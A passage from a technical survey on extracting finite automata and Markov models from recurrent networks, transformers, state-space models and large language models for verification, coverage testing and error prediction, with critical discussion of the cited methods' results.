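A complete target automaton is rarely available for a practical task, but developers can often name some outputs that must never occur. Such a property does not specify the correct output for most strings. For the running example, the property could be that the network must reject every string that contains 0000. A network that rejects every string satisfies this property, so a network can pass the check and still be far from correct.

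In this setting, the extracted automaton is called a surrogate model because a program analyses it in place of the network. *A Survey of Model Learning Techniques for Recurrent Neural Networks* describes surrogates as models that allow analysis and verification methods still lacking for the network itself. One such method is model checking, in which a program searches all the states of a model for a violation of a property.

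The obvious procedure is to finish the extraction and then check the automaton. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* instead checks the property during learning:

1. L* proposes a hypothesis.
2. A model checker looks for a string that the hypothesis accepts and the property forbids.
3. If there is one, the program runs the network on it. If the network accepts it, the program reports a violation and stops. If the network rejects it, the hypothesis is wrong, and the string goes back to L* as a counterexample.
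4. If there is no such string, the program samples random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects. Any string it finds is either a violation or a new counterexample for L*.
5. If the sample contains no such string, the program reports that the property holds.

On the faulty network from the start of this section, this method finds a violation with two hypotheses. The first accepts every string, so the model checker returns 0000, the shortest string that the property forbids. The network rejects 0000, and L* uses it as a counterexample to build the four-state automaton with the faulty transition from q3 to q0. The model checker now returns 00001. The network accepts this string, so the violation is real. Both strings come from checking a hypothesis against the property, so the program needs no random strings.

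The automaton can then help show whether the error is isolated. While reading 00001, it reaches state q3, where each further 0 loops back to q3. Repeating the loop gives 000001, 0000001 and so on. If the network accepts these as well, the fault is probably systematic. *Property-Directed Verification* calls such a pattern a faulty flow. In tests with 138 specifications, the method found 109 violations, 81 of which led to a faulty flow. The paper also applies the method to networks that recognise contact sequences, which record who met whom in what order. The journal version is *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022).

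A reported violation is much stronger evidence than a report that none was found. The program has run the network on the string and obtained a verdict that the property forbids, so the violation is certain even if the automaton that suggested the string was unfaithful to the network. The only remaining possible error is that the user stated the wrong property.

A report that a property holds depends on the automaton. The model checker examines every string the automaton accepts, but the network may accept others, and the program looks for those only by sampling. The proof therefore guarantees only that, with a chosen level of confidence, violations make up no more than a chosen fraction of strings from the sampling distribution.

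For example, the network that accepts everything longer than 12 symbols violates the property on a string of 13 zeros. If the program samples only strings of up to 12 symbols, L* produces the correct four-state DFA. The model checker finds no violation in the DFA, and the program finds no disagreement between the DFA and the network in its sample, so it reports that the property holds. The approximate guarantee is true for the strings the program sampled, but the network still accepts thousands of forbidden strings of 13 symbols.

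In 2020, Mayr, Visca and Yovine proposed on-the-fly checking, which learns an automaton only for the violations, meaning the strings that the network accepts but the property forbids. To answer a membership query, the program checks both conditions.

If the network satisfies the property, this intersection is empty, and a DFA with a single rejecting state describes it exactly. The check gets no harder even if the network's other behaviour is too complicated for any DFA. In that case, a surrogate for the whole network might keep growing, with most of its states irrelevant to the property.

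The drawback is that an empty hypothesis does not indicate where a violation might be. Unless one of L*'s first few queries finds a violation, the program must find the first one by random sampling. This is easy in the faulty network, where more than one in six strings of ten symbols violate the property (179 of 1,024). For rare violations, the property-directed method has an advantage, since it can use what it has learned about the network to derive strings that might violate the property. Once sampling has found a first violation, on-the-fly checking can learn an automaton that describes the others.

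Both methods are forms of black-box checking, which combines automata learning with model checking for systems whose internals are unknown or too complex. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) lists black-box checking among the uses of AALpy, the open-source library in which Muškardin implemented the tests described above.

### Predicting errors during operation

For images and speech, a target automaton or even a useful property is hard to write down. DeepCover, by Golshanrad and Faghih, takes the correct answers from labelled examples instead. It uses one extracted model both to measure a test suite's coverage and to predict which of the network's answers are wrong.

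The program builds the model by running the network on its training data and grouping the hidden vectors with k-means. Each cluster becomes a state. If a later input produces a vector too far from the centre of an outlying cluster, the program creates a new state for it. The program takes every transition and output from the network, so the model cannot classify an input that the network has not processed and therefore cannot serve as an independent oracle.

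The experiments used LSTMs, GRUs and simple RNNs with 64 hidden units, trained either on handwritten digits or on recordings of eight spoken commands such as "stop" and "left". All had more than 95% accuracy except the simple RNN for speech, which Golshanrad and Faghih left out.

They chose the number of clusters partly by purity, the share of inputs for which the network's answer matches the most common answer in the cluster where the input ends. Purity therefore measures fidelity to the network, not correctness. For the digit GRU, 25 clusters had a purity of 97%, compared with 19% for the grid from DeepStellar. That grid was a weak baseline, however, because it had only seven states for ten digits.

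DeepCover's coverage criteria mostly concern the state in which an input ends. One counts the states in which a test input ends but no training input did. To evaluate the criteria, Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 altered inputs each. They tested statistically whether the network's accuracy on the inputs that reach a criterion's target states differed from its accuracy on the whole suites. Two datasets, several networks and two extraction methods gave ten cases for each criterion.

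| What the criterion counts | Tool that introduced it | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| End states that are new | DeepCover | 10 of 10 |
| Known end states together with the network's answer | DeepCover | 10 of 10 |
| Known end states | DeepCover | 6 of 10 |
| Known states anywhere on the path | DeepStellar | 5 of 10 |
| Known transitions | DeepStellar | 10 of 10 |

DeepCover's best criteria were thus more consistent than DeepStellar's state coverage but no more consistent than its transition coverage. A significant difference is also weak evidence of how useful a criterion is. Accuracy could be higher in the covered states, so that tests aimed at them would find fewer errors, and with 1,000 suites even a small difference can be significant. As with DeepCruiser, the experiment does not compare how many faults high-coverage and low-coverage suites find.

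To predict errors, Golshanrad and Faghih trained a decision tree on inputs for which they knew whether the network's answer was right. The tree uses six features of an input's path through the model, including the number of transitions that never occurred in training and the probability of the whole path. The most important feature is the share of training inputs ending in the same state that got the same answer from the network. If 100 training inputs ended in a state and the network classified 80 as "stop" and 20 as "go", a new input that ends there and is classified as "go" has a share of 20%, which makes an error more likely.

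The measure was again AUROC, this time for ranking errors above correct answers. It ranged from 0.79 to 0.87 with DeepStellar's grid as the model and from 0.87 to 0.93 with DeepCover's clusters, which scored higher on all five networks. The grid was the only baseline. A comparison with the network's own confidence in its answer would have been useful, because that confidence can be computed without a state machine or a second model.

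The share of equal answers accounted for 78% of the tree's predictive information, and the number of training inputs used to compute that share accounted for another 13%. Both depend only on where the input ended. The other four features, which describe the rest of the path, contributed about 9% together. Most of the prediction therefore comes from the clusters, and the transitions that make the model a state machine add little.

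A state's past error rate can serve as a statistical warning but not as an oracle, because it describes a group of earlier inputs and cannot determine whether a particular answer is correct. Suppose a network gets 5% of its inputs wrong, and the tree flags 85% of the errors and 15% of the correct answers, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.93. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 425 errors and 1,425 correct answers, and it misses 75 errors. More than three out of four warnings are false alarms. The warnings may still be useful if a voice-controlled wheelchair only asks the user to repeat a flagged command, but a tester could not count them as failures.

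Like DeepStellar's detector for adversarial inputs, the tree depends on the inputs used to train it. Golshanrad and Faghih acknowledge that it needs a representative set of labelled errors, which is difficult to collect. If the inputs change after deployment, the error rates may no longer apply.

Systematic faults are the hardest to detect in this way. In the faulty network from the running example, the string 0001 leads to the same hidden vector as the string 1. The network accepts every string that ends there, so the share of equal answers is 100%. If the training data included a 1 after 000, the transition is not new either. The tree would then be unlikely to flag 0001, although the network gets it wrong every time.

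## Extraction from small transformers

Transformers have largely replaced recurrent networks in language processing, and they have no hidden state that passes from one step to the next. A transformer first turns every symbol of the string into a vector, usually combined with information about the symbol's position. Each layer then computes new vectors for all positions at once. It does so through attention, a weighted average over the positions:

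b_i = Σ_j a_ij · V · y_j

Here y_j is the vector at position j, and V is a matrix of trained weights. The attention weights a_ij add up to 1 for each i and depend on the vectors at positions i and j. A small network then processes each position separately. After a fixed number of layers, the transformer computes its output from a final vector, often the one at the last position.

### No transition to follow

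Partition methods work because an RNN's hidden vector and the next symbol together determine the next hidden vector. A transformer's final vector does not have this property.

Suppose a transformer gives every position equal attention, and its final vector is a single number, the share of zeros in the string. The strings 10 and 1100 both produce 0.5, but after one more zero, the first produces 2/3 and the second 3/5. When two vectors in one region of an RNN's hidden-state space move to different regions, a finer partition can separate them, but no partition of this transformer's vectors can separate 10 from 1100 because their vectors are identical.

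If each position attends only to earlier ones, a program can store the vectors of all earlier positions and reuse them for the next symbol. But this store grows with every symbol, so it is not a fixed-size state. If positions also attend to later ones, a new symbol can change the vectors at all earlier positions.

L* can learn from a transformer because membership queries still work, provided the equivalence check needs only the model's accept-or-reject verdicts. Random sampling and tests derived from the hypothesis both meet this condition. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2023 competition that Muškardin's team won, which included transformers as well as RNNs. The winning entry treated both as black boxes.

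The transformer also assigns a vector to every prefix, but no function computes each vector from the previous one. The two methods published in 2024 differ in how they use what the transformer still provides.

### An imitation in between

Zhang, Wei and Sun obtained a transition function by training an RNN to imitate the transformer. Their transformers resembled BERT, a language model in which every position can attend to every other. They then applied L* to the RNN, using the guided search of Weiss and colleagues.

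On several languages, the extracted DFA agreed completely with the transformer. Agreement was only 0.76 on the fifth and sixth Tomita grammars and 0.69 on divisibility by 3. Some automata had about 30 states where a few would have been enough.

The lower scores may be even weaker than they look. If the test strings are random, half of them odd in length, and the transformer classifies them correctly, a one-state automaton that rejects everything would agree with it on about 75% of the strings for the fifth grammar, and about 67% for the sixth grammar and for divisibility by 3.

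Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, object that using an RNN to imitate the transformer changes what the DFA explains. The guided search partitions the RNN's hidden states, so the DFA's states correspond to regions of the RNN's space rather than to anything in the transformer. Adriaensen and Maene also consider the RNN unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already distinguish the automaton's states in some form.

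The RNN is a second source of error. If it disagrees with the transformer on 3% of the strings and the DFA disagrees with the RNN on 2%, the DFA may disagree with the transformer on anything from 1% to 5%. A counterexample from the guided search is certain to be real only for the RNN, so a tester has to run it on the transformer too.

Membership in the language Parity depends on whether a string has an odd or even number of ones. For this language, the RNN agreed with the transformer only about as often as expected by chance, but the DFA extracted from the RNN agreed with the transformer 99.6% of the time. If both figures come from the same strings, the DFA agreed with the RNN on only about half of them, which makes it a very poor model of the network it was extracted from.

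One possible explanation is that the RNN imitated the transformer well on short strings and badly on longer ones. L* makes mostly short queries, so it could have found the simple two-state rule before the RNN's errors appeared. The DFA would then apply the rule correctly at lengths where the RNN fails. In that case the high score depends on the transformer following the same simple rule, which the extraction does not establish.

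### Moore machines from the transformer's own vectors

Adriaensen and Maene apply the guided search directly to the transformer. They divide up the space of its final vectors, the activations from which the last layer computes the output. They use the map from a whole string to its final vector instead of a step from one vector to the next. They compare this map to an automaton's generalised transition function, which takes a whole string and returns the state it leads to.

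They extract Moore machines instead of DFAs. A Moore machine has states and transitions like a DFA, but each state outputs a label from any finite set, not just accept or reject. The only change to L* is that each cell of its table holds a label instead of a plus or a minus.

The labels make it possible to cover several common training tasks. In membership prediction, the network says whether the string belongs to the language. In character prediction, it lists the symbols that could come next in a valid string, including an end marker. In state prediction, it names the state of the target automaton. For binary strings without 000, the three tasks give these labels:

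| State | Membership prediction | Character prediction | State prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| q0 | accept | 0, 1 or end | q0 |
| q1 | accept | 0, 1 or end | q1 |
| q2 | accept | 1 or end | q2 |
| q3 | reject | none | q3 |

State prediction makes extraction much easier because the first column of the L* table, for the empty suffix, already separates all four states. L* needed two more columns to do this with membership labels.

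The training task also affects the vectors. An RNN trained on membership must keep the strings 1 and 10 apart, because the difference affects how it processes later symbols. A transformer recomputes everything from the full string, so its final vector only has to determine the verdict. Since 1 and 10 are both accepted, it could give them exactly the same final vector. The guided search would then find two states of the hypothesis in one region and be unable to split it. Training on state prediction avoids this, because the two strings need different outputs.

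Adriaensen and Maene used state prediction in their main experiment. They trained transformers with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers on 10,000 binary strings of 32 symbols, then tested them on strings of 100 symbols. They trained three transformers per language and limited each extraction to 30 seconds.

"First" contains the strings that start with a 1, and "Ones" contains the strings without a 0. The bracket languages require balanced brackets up to a fixed depth. In the grid languages, the symbols are moves left and right along a row of squares, and a move past the end has no effect. Accuracy is calculated over the last ten positions. The average correct length is how far the transformer gets, on average, without a mistake. It can be at most 101 because of a start marker.

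| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Average correct length | Target machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid with two squares | 100% | 101 | 3 of 3 |
| Grid with three squares | 95.0% | 77.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 1 | 99.6% | 88.1 | 3 of 3 |
| Brackets, depth 2 | 100% | 45.0 | 3 of 3 |
| First | 65.0% | 59.3 | 2 of 3 |
| Parity | 45.8% | 17.1 | 2 of 3 |

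Adriaensen and Maene conclude that their method finds the right automaton whenever the transformer has learned the language. The table supports this, but an extracted automaton that matches the target does not describe the transformer's behavior wherever the transformer is wrong. For brackets of depth 2, all three extractions returned the target automaton, although the transformers made their first mistake after 45 symbols on average.

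The perfect accuracy for that language is consistent with this. Once a string breaks the bracket rule, the correct state never changes, and nearly all the test strings probably break it before the last ten positions. The transformer could then score 100% on those positions by always giving the same answer.

### Why the search accepts Parity

The Parity transformers were no better than chance at the end of 100-symbol strings, but two of the three extractions returned the correct two-state machine, both within a quarter of a second. The third reached the time limit and returned a machine that matched its transformer slightly better.

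If the guided search has one region for an even number of ones and another for an odd number, it tries the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11, finds only these two regions and no conflict, and accepts the hypothesis. Adriaensen and Maene also gave L* all strings of length three initially and kept the aggressive first split, which can produce up to 1,024 regions. But strings of about ten symbols may be enough to reach even that many regions, and on average the transformers made no mistakes before the 17th symbol.

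With an RNN, there is an argument for extending the result to longer strings. The network applies the same function g at every step, so if all the vectors in a region behave alike, a long string passes through the same regions by the same transitions as the short ones. This argument doesn't apply to a transformer, because a long string is a new computation with different attention weights, so the search result for 11 doesn't imply anything about a string of 50 ones.

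Coverage measured on the two-state machine would be misleading. The string 0101 visits both states and uses all four transitions, so one four-symbol test gives full coverage even though the network fails on most long strings.

Extraction worked much better on a different kind of fault. Adriaensen and Maene also trained transformers only on strings that belong to the language, so the transformer for "Ones" never saw a 0 in training. Its accuracy on the last ten positions of the test strings was 0%. The extracted machines agreed with the transformers at every position of every test string, and all of them lacked the target's garbage state, the state for strings that no continuation can make valid. Without that state, the machine for "Ones" has a single state and gives the same output for every string, so anyone comparing it with the specification would see the error immediately.

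Sequence accuracy, a score researchers often combine with character prediction, can miss this fault. It counts a string as rejected as soon as the network marks one of its symbols as invalid, so later predictions don't affect the score. A network could treat a surplus closing bracket as having no effect, as in the grid languages, and still get a perfect score on the bracket language by marking that bracket as invalid. The extracted machine would reveal the fault because it also contains the states that follow the invalid symbol.

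### Languages that need a cycle

Parity, the fifth and sixth Tomita grammars and divisibility by 3 all require an automaton that cycles between states when certain strings are repeated. The two-state automaton for Parity, for example, switches state on each 1. By contrast, when any string is repeated, the automaton for strings without 000 eventually returns to the same state after each repetition.

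This is the difference between regular languages in general and the star-free languages. A star-free language can be built from single symbols, the empty string and the empty set using only union, concatenation and complement. The running example is star-free because it is the complement of "anything, then 000, then anything", and "anything" is the complement of the empty set. The language (ab)*, repetitions of ab, is also star-free, but (aa)*, the strings of an even number of a's, is not.

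Yang, Chiang and Angluin (2023), in *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages*, prove that a simplified kind of transformer also recognizes exactly the star-free languages. In their model, each position attends only to earlier positions (masking) and puts all its attention on a single one of them (hard attention). The input vectors contain no information about position.

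With sinusoidal position embeddings, which encode each position by waves of different frequencies, the same transformers recognise exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. AC⁰ includes (aa)*, because the position of the last symbol determines whether the length is even, but not Parity, where the positions of the ones can vary. Zhang, Wei and Sun's perfect score on (aa)* is therefore less surprising than it would be for Parity.

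Real transformers use soft attention, which spreads over many positions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model is idealised, but note that it comes closer to practice on Parity. Researchers have constructed soft-attention weights by hand that compute Parity, but experiments have repeatedly found that transformers fail to learn it.

### Sensitivity to single symbols

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the gap between what transformers can express and what they learn. Its central measure is average sensitivity, which is the number of positions in a string where changing the symbol would change the function's output, averaged over all strings of length n.

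For Parity, flipping any symbol changes the answer, so the average sensitivity equals the string length n. For "First", it is 1. For strings without 000, it is exactly 2 at length ten, compared with 10 for Parity.

High sensitivity is difficult for a transformer because attention takes averages. Changing one of n symbols typically shifts an average by only about 1/n, and the network has to turn this small shift into the opposite output. It can do this with very large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread and so magnifies small differences when the original spread is small. Hahn and Rofin prove that for Parity the weights, the magnification or both must grow with the length of the string.

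Such a solution is fragile. Their second theorem shows that, for functions as sensitive as Parity, even a tiny random change to the weights alters the output substantially on average once the strings are long enough. The weights that compute Parity are therefore isolated points, and a transformer very close to one of them can still fail beyond some length. This fits the Parity transformers of Adriaensen and Maene, which were right on short strings but did no better than chance on long ones.

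Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 symbols. For Parity, small random changes to the weights did more damage as the strings got longer. For three less sensitive functions, the damage was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew with length. The proofs apply to encoders without masking in the limit of very long strings, so they do not predict the length at which a particular transformer will fail.

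The same theory also applies to inputs missing from the training data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on some of the 1,024 binary strings of length ten, labelled by a random function, and then had them label the rest. The learned functions were less sensitive than the true ones. Adriaensen and Maene see the same tendency in the missing garbage states, because a language without such a state depends less on single symbols. Testers can therefore expect a transformer to fill gaps in its training data with a rule that is too simple.

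### Shortcuts instead of states

A transformer can also get the right answers without computing the automaton's states one after another. An automaton takes T steps to read a string of T symbols, while a transformer has a fixed number of layers, usually far fewer than T. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the string.

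One kind of shortcut combines transitions instead of following them. In the running example, the symbol 0 corresponds to a function that takes q0 to q1, q1 to q2, and both q2 and q3 to q3. Applying it twice gives the function for 00, which takes q0 to q2 and every other state to q3. For a string of eight symbols, one layer can combine the functions for neighbouring symbols into four, the next can combine these into two, and a third can combine those into one function for the whole string. Applying that function to q0 gives the final state. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has such a shortcut, with depth proportional to the logarithm of T.

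The vectors inside such a network represent functions on the states, not the states themselves, so a program that looks for q0 to q3 in the middle layers could fail to find them even if the network is completely correct.

Parity has an even shorter shortcut, in which attention counts all the ones at once and the small network that follows computes whether the count is odd. But that network has to learn the answer for each count separately, and some counts may never appear in training. For example, random strings of 100 symbols almost never contain more than 70 ones when zeros and ones are equally likely.

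Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to output the state after every symbol, for 19 different automata and strings of 100 symbols. With enough layers, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy for every automaton. On Parity, accuracy fell when the share of ones differed from training, especially on strings with unusual numbers of ones, as expected if the models used the counting shortcut. It also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. LSTMs stayed at 100% in all these tests.

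An automaton needs more than two states to describe the counting shortcut. Suppose a transformer correctly accepts strings with an odd number of ones as long as there are at most 70, and rejects every string with more. Its minimal DFA has 71 states because it has to count up to 70. L* will return the two-state parity automaton unless the equivalence check includes a string with at least 71 ones. Varying the number of ones is therefore more useful to a tester than revisiting the two states.

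Training with a scratchpad removes much of the problem. The transformer writes down the state after each symbol and reads it back for the next step. Each step is then easy, since the new state depends only on the previous state and the next symbol. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, transformers trained this way, with attention biased towards recent symbols, matched the LSTMs on longer strings and unusual counts. The written states also restore something like the transition that partition methods need, but this requires one pass through the network per symbol.

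### State-space models

Not every newer architecture lacks a transition function. State-space models, of which Mamba is a well-known example, process a sequence step by step and carry a vector along, as an RNN does. In the basic form, the update is linear:

x(t+1) = A · x(t) + B · u(t)

y(t) = C · x(t)

Here x is the state vector, u the input and y the output. Since x(t) and the next input determine x(t+1), a partition method can follow the transitions of such a model as it does in an RNN.

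*Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) does the reverse of extraction and turns a Moore machine into a state-space model that behaves identically. Each state becomes a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The matrix A leaves the vector unchanged, and the matrix B has one column for each pair of state and symbol. For example, if the machine moves from q2 to q3 on the symbol 0, the column for q2 and 0 has −1 in the position for q2 and +1 in the position for q3, so adding it to the vector moves the 1 from q2 to q3.

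The construction works only if the input u already contains the current state as well as the symbol. If u contained only the symbol, the construction would fail for the running example. Both symbols lead from q3 back to q3, so they would have to add the same vector. They would then also lead from q0 to the same state, but they need to lead to different ones. The linear update can therefore reproduce this automaton with one vector per state only if something outside it first combines the state and the symbol.

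Fishell and colleagues also compared ordinary training with automata learning on specifications from SYNTCOMP, a competition for programs that build controllers automatically. L* reproduced 77.3% of the systems perfectly, and RPNI, which learns an automaton from a fixed set of examples, reproduced 56.0%. State-space models trained from random weights scored 33.3%. The comparison is slightly uneven because L* could choose its own queries and the state-space models were judged by a different criterion, whether they predicted every output in a trace of 20 steps.

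One of the trained models reached 100% on the test traces, but its state vectors did not form clean groups. When Fishell and colleagues clustered the vectors, the clusters matched the automaton's states with an adjusted Rand index of 0.414, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They conclude that training had not recovered the automaton's structure. But they had reduced the vectors to two dimensions before clustering, and states that overlap there may be separate in the full space, since a model that keeps predicting correctly must encode the relevant differences somewhere in its state vector.

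The exact construction is most useful as a starting point for training. Fishell and colleagues built state-space models from automata for arbiters, controllers that decide which of several clients may use a shared resource. They added a little noise to the weights and trained the models on a harder task, in which the arbiter also had to keep each client's number of grants close to the average. No finite automaton can do this exactly, because it would have to track an unlimited history. On average, these models reached 90% accuracy 243 epochs (passes through the training data) earlier than models with random starting weights. But they needed much more memory, and some of the largest did not fit on the graphics card.

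The automaton that such a model starts from is a poor guide to the finished model's behaviour, because these models were right on only 10% to 50% of the new task at the start of training. A tester who receives the model knows this automaton, so it is still a natural first hypothesis for L*.

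## Large language models and the limits of extraction

A large language model is a transformer that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text so far. The missing transition function is the only obstacle to extraction that comes from its architecture. The others come from its vocabulary, size and task, and an equally large recurrent language model would share them.

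### The cost of a larger alphabet

L* extends every upper prefix in its table by every symbol of the alphabet. With s upper prefixes, k symbols and e suffixes, the table has up to s(k + 1) rows and s(k + 1)e entries. For the running example, this upper bound is 4 · 3 · 3 = 36 entries. The actual table had 27 because some extensions were already upper prefixes.

The next table assumes 100 prefixes, 50 suffixes and a model that answers 100 queries per second.

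| Symbols | Entries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5 million | 14 hours |
| 50,000 | 250 million | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 500 million | 58 days |

A single run of a language model returns the probability of every possible next token, which reduces the number of runs L* needs. But the L* table has a row for every one-token extension of each prefix, and each row still needs at least one run. With 100 prefixes and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 10 million runs before L* tests any suffixes longer than one token.

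The finished automaton would also be hard to use for testing. With 100 states, it would have 10 million transitions, most of them on tokens that make no sense at that point in a text. A test of 1,000 tokens can cover at most 1,000 transitions, so covering every transition would take at least 10,000 such tests.

### Obstacles that a recurrent model would share

L* can finish only if some finite automaton fits the answers. *Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) proves that its version of L* succeeds whenever the language model is regular. A model is regular if its prefixes fall into finitely many classes. Two prefixes share a class if the model's next-symbol probabilities match whenever the same continuation is added to both. The user decides what counts as a match, for example equality after rounding.

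They also describe a language model with infinitely many distinguishable prefixes that a single state approximates well. Its only symbol is a. Suppose that the probability of another a is 0.4 when the number of a's so far is 1, 3, 6, 10, 15 and so on, with ever larger gaps, and 0.6 otherwise. Any two prefixes with lengths in this series can be distinguished by adding the same number of a's to both. For example, adding two a's to a prefix of one gives three a's, where the probability is 0.4, and adding two to a prefix of three gives five, where it is 0.6. A learner with a tolerance of 0.15 could keep finding new states forever, although a one-state automaton that always gives 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.1.

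A large language model may not have even such a rough approximation. Its limited context makes the number of possible inputs finite, but still far too large to enumerate. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Theorists have had more success showing that transformers can imitate simple automata. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) cites a proof that one idealised type of transformer can express every n-gram model exactly. This is not evidence that a trained transformer imitates a simple automaton.

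L* also relies on getting the same answer every time, but *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes that two calls with the same prompt can return different strings. The difference comes from sampling. The network always computes the same probabilities for the same context, and a program then draws a token at random from them. A tester who can read the probabilities avoids the problem, but one who sees only the text has to estimate them. Estimating a single probability to within 5 percentage points can take about 385 samples at 95% confidence. Each sampled token also becomes part of the context for the next, so repeated runs soon follow different prefixes.

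Ordinary text also has no accept-or-reject target. Nobody can write a DFA for good summaries of news articles, because each article has many good summaries and whether a summary is good depends on the article. Even a perfectly faithful automaton would only give the probability that the model writes a certain summary, not whether that summary is good.

These limits do not depend on the transformer's use of attention. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* notes that recurrent and transformer language models convert their final scores into probabilities in the same way and train with the same loss. They differ in how they summarise the context. A recurrent model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need the same L* table and raise the same doubts about small automata, sampling and correctness. Its one advantage is that a program could track its hidden vector from step to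 step, as DeepCruiser did for speech recognition.

### Markov models of hidden states

*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied the kind of state model used in DeepStellar to large language models. The program records the output of every layer after each token, which in Llama-7b is 131,072 numbers (32 layers of 4,096). As in DeepStellar, it reduces these by principal component analysis, to between 3 and 2,048 numbers, and builds a Markov chain from the result. It can also use clusters instead of grid cells, and a hidden Markov model (HMM) instead of the Markov chain. An HMM has a second set of states behind the observed ones, and the program adjusts their probabilities to make the recorded sequences as likely as possible.

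A Markov chain does not need a transition function, because it gives a probability to each successor that a state had in the recorded texts. It therefore describes which states followed each other in those texts, but not how the transformer got from one to the next.

To detect false answers, the program then scores each state by the average truthfulness of the recorded answers that passed through it. It scores a new answer by averaging the scores of the states the answer visits. Asked whether water vapour or air is denser, the model wrongly chose water vapour. Its answer scored 0.04, and the state at the word "denser" scored 0.01. To detect unusual or adversarial inputs, the program uses transition probabilities instead.

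Song and colleagues tested 180 combinations of settings on three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The tasks were detecting sentences rewritten in another style (such as Shakespeare's), adversarial inputs, false answers to questions, faulty programs and bad summaries of code. For each combination, they checked whether transition probabilities differed significantly between normal and abnormal inputs. The table gives AUROC values only for the combinations where they did.

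| Task | Language model | Settings that passed | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten sentences | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Rewritten sentences | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial inputs | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial inputs | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
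| Faulty programs (HumanEval) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Faulty programs (MBPP) | CodeLlama-13b | 49% | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Bad code summaries (CodeSearchNet) | CodeLlama-13b | 36% | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Bad code summaries (TL-CodeSum) | CodeLlama-13b | 35% | 0.70 | 0.74 |

Song and colleagues call the detection effective because it beats random guessing, which scores 0.5. The hidden states evidently contain some information about errors, but the typical result is weak. A user who picked one of the 180 settings at random would probably do worse than the means suggest, since the means exclude between a third and four fifths of the settings. The best value, 0.90, comes from a dataset with only 164 problems, so it may be partly due to chance.

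The five best settings on each task used a Markov chain rather than an HMM. Song and colleagues suspect that the HMM loses information because it adds a second layer of abstraction.

They also defined twelve measures of the state model's quality. Six concern the model itself, including how much it compresses the data, how often a small disturbance moves a vector to another state, and how well the model fits the training data. The other six concern the scores. Models with more dimensions usually fitted better and had fewer unknown states in new texts, but small disturbances changed their states more often. The precision of the states' scores correlated most closely with AUROC (0.81 to 1.00), as expected, because the detector uses those scores.

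One of the measures, called coverage, counts the states and transitions in the test data that are missing from the model. Unlike poor test coverage, a poor value here indicates gaps in the model rather than in the test suite.

A tester could still measure coverage of the model's states, but the denominator would be as arbitrary as in DeepStellar. One of the best settings for adversarial inputs had ten dimensions with ten intervals each, or 10 billion cells. Even if each of the dataset's 11,484 texts had 1,000 tokens, together they could visit only about 0.1% of the cells, so the denominator would have to be the number of cells that recorded texts had visited. Like DeepCover's predictions, the scores are only warnings, and they depend on earlier judgements of correctness. For TruthfulQA and the code summaries, other language models made those judgements.

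### A weighted automaton for one attention layer

In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) extract a weighted automaton from a transformer, with the aim of formal verification. The transformer has a single attention layer, in which each position attends to itself and all earlier ones. It has no position information and no feed-forward network after attention. They first convert it into an RNN and then use a Hankel matrix to extract the automaton from the RNN.

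The RNN computes attention by going through the positions one at a time. For the positions read so far, it keeps the logarithm of the total attention weight and the weighted average of the value vectors. At each position, it adds the new weight to the total and mixes the new value vector into the average in proportion to its weight. After the last position, the average is the result of attention.

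The published construction then mistakenly divides this average by the total weight. If two positions have the values 2 and 4 and a weight of 1 each, the stored average after the second position is correctly 3, but the final division turns it into 1.5. Leaving out the division fixes this.

A more serious problem is that the attention weights depend on a query vector, which the transformer computes from the last symbol. Each new symbol changes the query, so the RNN has to start again with new weights for every earlier position. It therefore cannot use the stored total and average as a state to update with the next symbol.

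For a single layer without position information, an RNN could solve this by keeping a separate total and average for every symbol that might come last, because the query depends only on the current symbol. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the RNN's state would contain about 410 million numbers. The method fails at the second layer, where the query depends on the whole text so far.

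The second step takes all strings up to a chosen length as the prefixes and suffixes of the Hankel matrix. Agarwal and colleagues prove that if the matrix has rank r, an automaton with r states matches the RNN on every string up to that length. If the program only approximates the matrix, the error on each string is at most proportional to the error in the matrix. They also bound the total error over strings of all lengths if long strings are rare.

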